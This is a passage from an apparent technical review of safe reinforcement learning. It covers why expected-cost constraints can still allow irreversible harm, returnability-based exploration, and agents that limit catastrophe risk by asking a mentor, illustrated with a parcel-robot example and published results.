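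Sometimes only a method's label has changed. García and Fernández's 2015 survey lists Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 method as risk-sensitive. Kushwaha and colleagues, in their summary of that survey's categories, give the same method as an example of a constrained criterion. Both labels fit because the method has a weighted objective and a risk threshold.

Returnability has become less prominent. Kim and colleagues treated it as part of what made a state safe. Gu and colleagues include it among five definitions of safety, but it appears in neither of their main tables. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that real agents often cannot recover from a catastrophic action, but exclude returnability from their framework, along with limits on variance and rules written in formal logic or ordinary language.

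According to Zhao and colleagues, SafeExpOpt-MDP lets an agent enter a state only if the state is safe, is one step from a safe state, and allows a return to a safe state. Wachi and colleagues list the algorithm under almost-sure fixed limits, which cover the first condition but do not require that the agent can return. For example, a robot that rolled gently through a one-way door into an empty room could satisfy such a limit forever, even though it could not go back.

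### Reasons for the shift

Krasowski and colleagues attribute part of the change to deep learning, which increased the need for formal guarantees as neural-network learners became practical for real machines. Wachi and colleagues chose constraints because they considered these a growing and powerful group of methods. Kushwaha and colleagues call CMDPs the "prevalent formalism" and add that expected costs cover many practical cases and have a well-developed theory.

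They set aside robust reinforcement learning because it deals with uncertainty about the world, which they consider a different problem from meeting an explicit constraint. They also set aside human supervision, which can prevent disasters during training, because they don't think it can scale indefinitely. García and Fernández had already noted that constant monitoring takes time and money, and that the same teacher may intervene once but not in a very similar situation later.

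The 2015 survey itself provides the strongest argument for the narrower field. García and Fernández complained that researchers used so many kinds of risk that it was hard to design a shared benchmark. One method might aim for a predictable return while another tried to stay near familiar states, so their safe policies had little in common. With a shared cost function and budget, researchers can run different algorithms on the same task and compare the violations. They can also prove results for a whole class of problems, as in the work on regret.

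Much of the older work also fits the newer framework. A CVaR objective can become a CVaR constraint, and a demonstrator's policy can be the safe policy that learning starts from. Some separations are harder to defend. For example, a budget that must hold under every plausible fall probability involves both of the problems that Kushwaha and colleagues separate.

The main argument against the narrowing is that a constraint specifies which policies are acceptable but doesn't give the agent the knowledge it needs to follow one. A parcel robot that must never fall still has to find out where the stairwell is. García and Fernández doubted that the constraints in use at the time could prevent immediate disasters, and argued that avoiding every disaster requires outside information.

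Newer work usually assumes that this information is available, for example as a known model or a safe first policy. That is reasonable when the designer has one. A designer with a new machine and no record of its failures must first decide how the agent will learn about danger without experiencing it. Half of the 2015 classification is built around that question. Among the later surveys, the one by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to addressing it, by grouping methods according to what designers know about the machine.

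## Why satisfying a constraint can still permit irreversible harm

A policy can meet its constraint exactly and still destroy the robot it controls. The argument for this has three premises about how designers set up the constraint and two about what anyone knows about the harm beforehand. There is a good reply to each premise, but every reply has a drawback.

### A positive budget puts a price on harm

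An expected-cost budget above zero allows a high-cost harm to happen sometimes. Raising the cost of a fall from 100 to 10,000 makes the parcel robot's permitted falls a hundred times rarer but doesn't rule them out. If the dangerous route earns more reward, the best policy will take it as often as the budget allows. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal policy for a CMDP can mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour. The robot's coin toss between routes A and C is such a mixture.

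Setting the budget to zero or imposing a limit at every step would rule out route C, but it might also rule out every other route, as with the noisy drone of Ganai and colleagues. Designers can check for this in practice with the algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki, which starts from the policy with the least risk. If even that policy is too risky, they have to accept more risk or leave the robot switched off.

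Today's learners can also fail to meet a zero budget, whether or not some policy could meet it. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of units to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where a unit that dies stays dead for the rest of the battle. They compared three methods under a limit of zero casualties. Only one method met the limit, on one of 12 maps, and only after two million steps of play. On a map with eight units a side, their own method won 95 per cent of battles and lost an average of about two units per battle.

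Weighting cost more heavily did not always help. When the researchers weighted cost five times as heavily as reward, the agents avoided combat and never won. Their cost rose to the maximum of 8 because the benchmark also counts surviving units toward the cost if enemies remain at the end.

### Discounting makes late harm cheap

With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066. At step 1,000 the weight is about 0.00004, a figure that *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) calculates for rewards. If a fall counts as a loss of 100 and the constraint limits the total discounted loss to 1, even a fall that is certain to happen is allowed at step 459 or later, so an agent can meet the constraint by postponing the harm.

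Designers can leave the cost of failure undiscounted, so that its expected total equals the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki note that discounted risk is never higher than the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. A policy can therefore pass a test of discounted risk and fail the undiscounted one, but not the reverse.

However, learning without discounting is harder. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* studied tasks of up to 2,000 steps and scored the results without discounting. Training with a lower discount factor still gave better final scores, and earlier studies had also found undiscounted training unstable. Those results concern reward, but estimating distant cost probably has similar problems.

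Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm may oscillate if it discounts reward but not risk. If both have the same discount factor, the algorithm converges in finite problems for any fixed weight $\xi$ on reward. But its objective is then equivalent to maximizing reward with a fixed penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state, which is the kind of penalty that a separate cost was meant to replace. As a compromise, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with discounted risk and using undiscounted risk to decide when $\xi$ is high enough. In their grid world, this produced the same policy as learning with undiscounted risk.

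### Each episode assumes a working robot

Most guarantees apply to each episode separately and assume that another episode will follow. In the StarCraft battles, every new battle starts with a full team. Real machines often can't start over like this. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash.

Suppose nobody replaces the parcel robot after a fall. It earns 10 for a crossing by route C only if it has survived every crossing so far, so its expected total return over $n$ crossings is

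$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 10 \times 0.99^k = 990\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

Over 100 crossings, route C's expected total is about 628, compared with 800 for route B. If the robot were replaced after every fall, route C's expected total would be 990. The robot's chance of surviving all 100 crossings on route C is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. Route C has the higher expected total for up to 45 crossings, and route B has the higher total from 46 onward.

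A robot that maximises return over its whole working life is therefore more careful, but only until near the end. Taking route C instead of route B adds 1.9 to the expected return of the present crossing and lowers the expected return from all later crossings by 1 per cent. Route C gives the higher expected total whenever the later return is below 190, which is true for the last 22 crossings.

| Plan for 100 crossings without replacement | Expected total return | Chance of survival |
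|---|---|---|
| Route C every time | 628 | 37% |
| Route B every time | 800 | 100% |
| Route B 78 times, then route C 22 times | 820 | 80% |
| Route B 99 times, then route C once | 802 | 99% |

Expected cost can be lower when nobody replaces the robot after a fall. With replacements, 100 crossings by route C have an expected cost of 100. Without them, the robot can fall only once, so the expected cost is 63. A policy that destroys the robot with a probability of 63 per cent therefore satisfies a budget of 100 for the whole series.

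A destroyed robot commits no further violations, so its record from then on is perfect. Plaut and colleagues find a similar fault in some definitions of regret, which compare the agent with the best policy only in the states the agent reaches. Once an agent is stuck in the low-reward state of "Heaven or Hell", its regret stops growing because no action there does better.

The best reply is to treat the robot's working life as one episode and cap the probability of a fall during that episode. With a cap of 1 per cent, the robot may take route C once, and should ideally save that crossing for last. This works if the designers already know the odds, but a learner would have only one episode to learn from. Constrained methods that allow for catastrophe usually rely on prior knowledge instead, and Plaut and colleagues point out that some methods with a known safe policy still need periodic resets.

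### A learned cost needs examples of the harm

Suppose the parcel robot learns to predict cost from 100 crossings by route C, none of which included a fall. It therefore predicts a cost of 0 for route C. The robot scores each route by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its predicted cost, and chooses the route with the highest score. Raising $\lambda$ lowers only the score of route B, where the robot has correctly learned to expect bumps, and leaves route C's score unchanged no matter how high $\lambda$ gets.

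Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which the cost model was trained without examples of the unsafe event, so it rates both available actions as safe. The measured cost stays above the limit and the multiplier grows forever, but the policy remains unsafe because nothing in the model favours the safer action.

Their trained agents had a milder version of the problem. The agents practise in a learned model of the world, which predicted less cost than occurred in 17 of 18 training runs. The shortfall was about a third in the StarCraft battle with eight units a side and in a task with a simulated running robot. In the battle, the model's estimates of cost at each recorded step were almost right on average, with an error below 1 per cent of the total. The larger error therefore seems to have come from predicting what would happen next, rather than from estimating the harm in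 a given step.

Shmueli and Shperberg reply by setting the multiplier from the cost of real episodes. They prove that if the multiplier and policy settle, they settle where the real expected cost meets the limit, even if the model is biased. The proof does not limit how many episodes break the constraint before then. In the battle with eight units a side, the average cost was 2.05, compared with 2.49 when the multiplier was based on predicted cost. But the agent has to incur a cost before it can be measured, which is too late if the harm can happen only once. Designers can instead supply examples from a simulator or from other robots' accidents, as long as these resemble what their own robot might do.

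### Somebody has to name the harm

Even a perfect prediction of cost covers only the harms that the cost function records. Suppose the parcel robot leaves a freezer open while crossing a laboratory, and irreplaceable samples thaw overnight. If the designers assigned costs only to bumps and falls, the crossing has a cost of 0 and satisfies any budget, step limit or chance constraint based on that cost.

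*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes between omitting a harm from the specification and underestimating a known hazard. An agent can meet its constraint according to its own model even if that model mispredicts the real cost or the designers' specification leaves out a relevant harm.

The best response is caution in unfamiliar states, because it doesn't require a complete list of harms. The agent stops or asks for help whenever its situation is unlike those it knows. This works only if unfamiliarity is a good sign of danger, but the laboratory freezer may look like any other cupboard the robot has opened. *Towards Safe World Models* also cites an earlier method, COMBO, whose developers reported cases in which explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

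A cautious agent can also need a great deal of supervision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

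Even then, progress can be slow. In the 2025 work by Plaut and colleagues, which also aims for high reward, the bound on regret over $T$ steps grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Halving the bound on average regret per step takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps. That is 16 times as many with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

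### Rare severe failures in recent tests

Studies from 2026 have measured how badly policies can fail while meeting an average cost budget. Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated robots on navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, then tested each final policy on 100 new episodes. In PointGoal1 the robot must reach a series of goals, and in PointPush1 it must push a box. SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC, a standard algorithm, while OQ-SAC, which they adapted from earlier work, penalises the tail of the predicted cost distribution.

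| Task and method | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 |
| PointGoal1, Constrained Policy Optimization | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1, OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 |

In the first row, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for about 95 per cent of the total cost. Both methods earned almost no reward on PointPush1, and Constrained Policy Optimization earned 2.9 on PointGoal1, where others earned about 25, so these policies were not trading safety for success either. Each row averages only three training runs, and the tail varied widely between them.

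Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1, one of which included the remaining budget in the state, as in Sauté RL. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. With walking and running robots, several methods brought the average cost of the worst tenth within budget without losing the return, and in single training runs a lower target for average cost was enough to do this.

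Moghimi and Ávila Pires had more success with navigation by changing what they constrained. If $C$ is the total cost of a run and $b$ is the budget, their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\ C - b\}\right] \le 0.$$

The excess over the budget is never negative, so its average can be zero only if almost every run stays within budget. In practice they allow a small tolerance, which lets the multiplier come down again once the policy is good enough. They tested the constraint with a simulated car and a budget of 25:

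| Constraint | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost (three versions) | 19–24 | 29–36% | 46–54 | 34–37 |
| Excess cost, one policy for many budgets | 11 | 9.4% | 31 | 33 |
| Excess cost, trained for this budget | 3 | 0.7% | 33 | 30 |

All three versions with a constraint on expected cost met the budget on average, but each exceeded it in roughly a third of episodes. In the last row, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can have been at most about 26. The failures in PointGoal1 therefore don't show that navigation makes it impossible to keep the worst episodes safe, although the two results come from different robots and learning methods.

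Counting violations can also hide how severe they are. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a multiplier to one method reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21 to 18.4 per cent in a task with a four-legged robot. But the average excess cost, counting episodes within budget as zero, rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so the episodes that went over budget did so by a considerably larger amount on average.

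None of these benchmarks measures irreversible harm over a machine's working life. A simulated robot that enters a hazard zone can drive out again, and the simulation resets for the next episode. The results show that some episodes can be severe even when the average is acceptable, but they don't show how often a real machine would do permanent damage.

### Three criticisms from 2015

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández made three criticisms of constrained methods, and these have aged differently.

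The right threshold, or budget, is hard to choose because it may be too permissive or too restrictive. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train a policy that takes the budget as an input, so designers can change it without retraining and more easily see what each choice would do. In a task with three separate costs, the return was −0.33 when all three budgets were zero. Raising only the budget for setting vases in motion to 25 increased the return to 6.58, while the same change to the budget for hazards increased it to 2.36. Designers still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

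The survey's next criticism was that constraints do not prevent "fatal consequences in the short term". This remains true of budgets on expected cost, the most common kind of constraint. A robot that may take route C on one crossing in 200 can fall on its first crossing, even if expected cost is proven never to exceed the budget. Limits that hold at every step from the start of learning do prevent such harm, but they require designers to have enough prior knowledge, such as a safe starting region and which states can follow each action.

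García and Fernández also objected that constrained methods tied risk to the return or its variance, which does not suit most dangerous tasks. This objection is largely out of date, because current methods usually record harm as a separate cost. However, designers must then name every harm that the cost should cover.

### What the formalism is to blame for

Much of the danger comes from choices that a CMDP does not force on anyone. Its costs can be undiscounted, each kind of harm can have its own budget, and an episode can last for a machine's whole working life. If the first irreversible harm costs 1 and everything else costs 0, as in the drone problem of Shi and colleagues, the constraint becomes

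$$\Pr(\text{irreversible harm during the working life}) \le \delta.$$

Under such a constraint, the robot cannot offset a fall by avoiding bumps, and a late fall counts as much as an early one. A positive $\delta$ still permits some harm, but the designers have accepted that risk explicitly.

Common benchmarks often add different harms together, apply one budget to the total and reset everything after each episode. Adding harms together may not even improve performance. In the task with vases, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each of the three costs its own budget of 15, and the resulting policy earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. With a single combined cost, their method earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2.

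Even with well-chosen costs, a CMDP constraint averages over histories, so it can let the robot keep walking when the robot detects that the floor by the stairwell is wet. A limit at every step would fix this flaw in the formalism. But every method that relies on a recorded cost, including step limits, chance constraints and CVaR, still needs examples and a complete list of harms. For example, a stricter constraint on bumps and falls would not protect the samples in the freezer.

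## Notions built for irreversible harm

Two notions of safety deal with irreversible harm without assigning a penalty to every kind of damage. One requires the agent to remain able to return to its starting state. The other limits the total probability of a catastrophe over the whole time the agent operates, and most methods for achieving this let the agent ask a mentor for help.

### Keeping a way back

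An MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Almost all exploration methods assume this. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical machines would break before exploring much. They want the agent to preserve ergodicity through its own choices, as a skier does by avoiding a valley with no lift.

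Their definition uses a home state $s_0$ and a recall time $T$, the random moment when an operator ends the exploration. An exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\left(\pi_r \text{ leads from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0\right) \ge \delta,$$

where $s_T$ is the state the agent has reached by the recall time. Here δ is a chance of success, so a higher value is stricter. The probability takes in luck, the timing of the recall and the designers' uncertainty about the environment. With $\delta = 0.98$, a robot helicopter must have a 98 per cent chance of landing safely when its operator recalls it. Moldovan and Abbeel do not demand certainty, because a real machine nearly always has some small chance of breaking.

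They also show why three simpler definitions fail. These examples follow the same logic as theirs:

- *The agent stays within a list of safe states.* A robot with a 1 per cent chance of falling each time it crosses a wet landing can probably cross once and get home. If it crosses a thousand times, it will almost certainly fall. Whether the landing is safe depends on the policy.
- *A way home exists in every possible world.* Suppose one of two doors leads home, the other leads into a stairwell, and the robot cannot tell which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only an even chance of finding it.
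- *A way home exists in the average world.* Suppose there is an even chance that a door is stuck for good. In the average world, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying always gets out. In reality, there is an even chance that it never does.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner cannot avoid an irreversible outcome if it is given only the average next state.

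### A penalty for uncertainty

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof encodes the logic puzzle 3-SAT as a journey home with one stage for each statement in the puzzle. The agent does not know the values of the puzzle's variables, and it can pass a stage only if at least one of three variables has the right value. It therefore has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution.

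Moldovan and Abbeel get round this by replacing all the possible worlds with the average one and adding a penalty for uncertainty. If $\bar{P}$ is the average of the possible transition functions $P$, the penalty is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right\}\right].$$

It is zero if the designers know the transition probabilities and negative if they do not. The penalised chance of getting home is never higher than the true chance, so a policy that passes the penalised test is δ-safe. The computation has two steps:

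1. For every state, find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of reaching home. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. Find the exploring policy that learns the most, subject to a penalised chance of return of at least δ at the recall time. This is a CMDP, which a linear program can solve.

Suppose the robot is behind a door that works with probability 0.9 and is otherwise stuck for good. Each attempt to open it has a penalty of $-2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.18$, so the penalised chance of return, $v$, satisfies

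$$v = -0.18 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1\,v,$$

which gives $v = 0.8$. The true chance is 0.9, and the average world without a penalty would give 1. The method doubles the chance of failure from 10 to 20 per cent. Moldovan and Abbeel noticed the same factor of two in their own experiments.

Those experiments began with grids of squares at different heights, where the agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a pit. The safe explorer didn't descend until it had seen a way back up. In randomly generated grids, it uncovered more squares on average than the ordinary explorer, because a stuck agent learns nothing new.

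The researchers then simulated a rover on two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend 45-degree slopes but climb only 5-degree ones.

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty about terrain removed (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover promptly got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to keep a 98 per cent chance of return in the average world alone did just as badly, which undermines the argument for using the average world. A requirement of 100 per cent ruled out exploration altogether. The rover that learned most was allowed a 30 per cent chance of never coming back, which may be tolerable for a cheap rover but not for a passenger aircraft.

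The agent replans after every step, and the guarantee covers each plan separately. If each of 100 successive plans took the full 2 per cent risk it was allowed, and the risks were independent, the chance of still having a way home would be $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 per cent.

### Returnability, step by step

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) reduce the computation by assuming that the agent knows where each action leads and has to learn only which states are safe. The agent may enter a state only if it can classify that state as safe, reach it from states already known to be safe, and return to them through safe states.

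A simple operator checks the last condition. If $H$ is the set of states to return to and $S$ is the set of safe states, then

$$R(H) = H \cup \{s \in S : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } H\}.$$

Applying the operator once gives the states at most one step from $H$. Applying it again to the result gives those within two steps, and so on until it adds no new states.

Suppose the parcel robot has to be able to return to its dock, and every place below except the stairwell is safe:

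| Place | Next places the robot can go | Round in which the operator adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Hall | Start |
| Hall | Dock, office, storeroom, balcony | 1 |
| Lab | Hall | 2 |
| Office | Lab | 3 |
| Storeroom | None | Never |
| Balcony | Stairwell | Never |
| Stairwell (unsafe) | Dock | Never |

The robot may go through the one-way door into the office because it can get home through the lab. It may not enter the storeroom, which has no exit, or the balcony, whose only exit is the stairwell. A limit applied at every step would allow the robot to enter the storeroom.

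The SafeMDP algorithm combines this operator with measurements of a safety feature that changes smoothly from place to place, such as ground height. With a chosen probability, it never visits an unsafe state, and it eventually explores, to a set accuracy, everywhere it can safely reach and return from. The proof assumes that the robot starts in a known safe set and that each action has a single, known result.

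Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre patch of simulated Martian terrain with a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. The algorithm explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. A version that checked slopes but not whether the rover could return soon had no safe path onward. Another version checked whether the rover could return but ignored slopes. Because its map showed flat terrain, it judged that the rover could return from anywhere, and it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The successful run used less cautious confidence bounds than the theorem requires, so it is evidence for the method but does not test the theorem's guarantee.

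### One-way doors and broken vases

Requiring returnability can forbid harmless actions. If the parcel belongs in the storeroom and a colleague will collect the robot on Monday, entering is harmless, but the requirement still forbids it. *When to Ask for Help* avoids such cases by assuming that the best policy never leaves the part of the environment connected to the start.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal. Under this definition, being stuck in the storeroom is not an irreversible outcome if the goal is to deliver the parcel there. But the definition also excludes any permanent damage that leaves the goal reachable.

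A rule that requires a robot to be able to return to its original state may not prevent harm to others. A robot that smashes a vase can still drive back to its dock, so the rule forbids breaking the vase only if the state includes the vase as well as the robot's position. But the robot also can't undo the wear on its tyres or take back a parcel somebody has opened, so a rule that demands an exact return would forbid almost everything the robot is meant to do.

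Designers can define home as a set of acceptable states that includes worn tyres but excludes broken vases. They then have to decide which differences matter, and someone who forgot the laboratory freezer when assigning costs could easily forget it again when defining this set.

Where people can repair the damage, a weaker notion of safety may be enough. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* learns which states are irreversible and calls a supervisor when it predicts that it is stuck. Until the supervisor resets the agent, every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible. The supervisor can therefore use binary search to find when the agent got stuck, which takes about 17 labels for 100,000 steps. In simulated object-handling tasks, the agent needed around 100 interventions in three million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It still has to enter some irreversible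 states to learn about them, so this approach does not suit damage that nobody can repair.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

The 2024 work by Plaut and colleagues drops the idea of a way back and counts only whether a catastrophe happens. At each step, the agent sees an input $x_t$, which describes its situation, and then chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product

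$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

When rewards are multiplied, a single reward of zero makes the total zero, and later gains cannot make up for it as they can when rewards are added.

If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is the difference between two chances of survival:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Plaut and colleagues require the expected value of this total to approach zero as $T$ grows. Most results on violations during learning promise only that the average per step approaches zero, which is far too weak for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe at step $t$ is $0.01/\sqrt{t}$, so the agent keeps getting safer:

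| Steps | Chance of catastrophe at the last step | Average chance per step | Chance of surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.19% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 2 in a billion |

The average chance of a catastrophe per step approaches zero, but the chances add up to about $0.02\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. This sum grows without limit, so a catastrophe is almost sure to happen eventually. If the chance at step $t$ were $0.01/t^2$, the sum would stay below 0.017 and the agent would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever.

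The total risk can shrink as the number of steps $T$ grows because the designers choose the agent's settings for a particular $T$. With a larger $T$, the agent makes more queries and its mistakes are less serious.

### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks its mentor can fail even when the mentor is perfect. For the proof, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Wrong actions are only slightly dangerous, but the agent has to guess in every section it has not asked about.

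Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and a wrong action has at most a 0.005 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving all million steps is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor survives for certain.

The construction depends on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, simple class. One standard measure of a class's complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. The class of rules "stop if the floor is wetter than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the robot stop on the drier of two floors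 and drive over the wetter one. Using this measure also requires assuming that the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, and a heavier weight means that the policy has agreed with the mentor more often. At each step, it works roughly as follows:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor anyway and update the weights.
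2. Otherwise, propose an action from a policy drawn according to the weights.
3. Among earlier inputs where the mentor chose that same action, find the one most similar to the present input.
4. If even that one is too different, ask the mentor and follow the answer. If not, take the proposed action.

The third step uses only cases with the same action, because the mentor stopping at a place is no evidence that driving on is safe.

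For this to work, advice has to carry over to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The left-hand side compares two actions the agent could take at the present input $x$, the mentor's action for $x$ and the mentor's action for an earlier input $x'$. Suppose $L$ is 0.01 per metre and the mentor drove straight on at a spot half a metre away. Then driving straight on here is at most 0.5 percentage points riskier than what the mentor would do here.

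The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity check limits the harm each disagreement can do. A stricter check makes mistakes cheaper but leads to more questions. With $n$ dimensions describing an input, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the published bounds are

$$\text{regret: } T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{questions: } T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

For a million steps and one dimension, that is a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten dimensions, the regret is 0.52 with 720,000 questions, so the agent would ask questions on most steps and the guarantee would still be weak.

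The agent never observes the payoffs, just as people in practice learn whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, and nobody has to define what counts as a catastrophe.

### Earning reward without resets

An agent that delivers parcels has to do more than survive. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the method to an agent that must earn reward in an MDP with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret now compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and then follow separate trajectories. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret keeps growing until the run ends.

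The algorithm does not need to change. Because its safety guarantee covers every suitable payoff function, it also covers functions that measure how far the agent's actions push it off the mentor's path. If $\epsilon$ bounds the total drift over the whole run, then at any step the agent is at most $\epsilon$ more likely than the mentor to be in any given set of bad states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a similarity assumption on rewards too, the total loss is at most

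$$(T+1)\,\epsilon.$$

If the drift shrinks towards zero, the loss therefore grows more slowly than $T$, and the average loss per step approaches zero. A separate argument removes the need for the similarity assumption on rewards.

Plaut and colleagues describe their result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets while becoming self-sufficient. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to search a very large set of candidate policies.

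### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace similarity with beliefs about how the world might work. Their agent starts with a weight for each of infinitely many possible world models and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it gathers evidence. It then takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, and plans for the worst of them. If $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ is this set, the agent solves

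$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$. This resembles a robust MDP, except that the set changes as the agent learns and the worlds need not be Markov.

Pessimism discourages trying anything new, so the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor. To decide when, it samples one world model and one mentor model from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds the value of its own pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers.

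The safety result is more unusual. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a fire in the building. One possible world model matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. No evidence can count against this model relative to the true one until $E$ happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep it in the set, any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. With $w_E$ for the initial weight of that model, the theorem is

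$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The designers do not need to describe $E$ or even know about it, but the agent must be very pessimistic. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor takes every action, which could greatly increase the weight on the true model and so lower the $\beta$ required.

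The same argument applies to harmless novelty. The first delivery to a new floor is as unprecedented as a fire, and if its model has as much weight as the fire's, the agent will leave the delivery to the mentor. The agent can still do better than the mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns one half. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give this as an advantage over imitating the mentor, though they argue only informally that the agent would outperform people in complex settings.

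Unlike the method of Plaut and colleagues, pessimism doesn't require a measure of similarity or a simple class of mentor policies. But it does require the true world to be among the models, and updating beliefs over so many models is intractable. Its performance result also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to achieve that performance. Plaut and colleagues add that results of this kind measure performance from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent can satisfy them even if it is already in Hell.

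### Doing nothing instead of asking

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor to ask. The agent can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which always earns zero. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the reward changes gradually with distance from familiar inputs.

An agent that always acts on its first step can provably have an infinite expected loss if inputs are sometimes extremely unfamiliar. If every input is far from the familiar ones, acting might earn a reward of 1 each time or be disastrous, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk, so it can do no better than never act. One algorithm balances these risks by acting only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and stopping wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret approaches zero if inputs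 come independently from a fixed distribution.

All of this works only if doing nothing is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a parcel robot in a corridor, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

### A fallible mentor, a known class and new dangers

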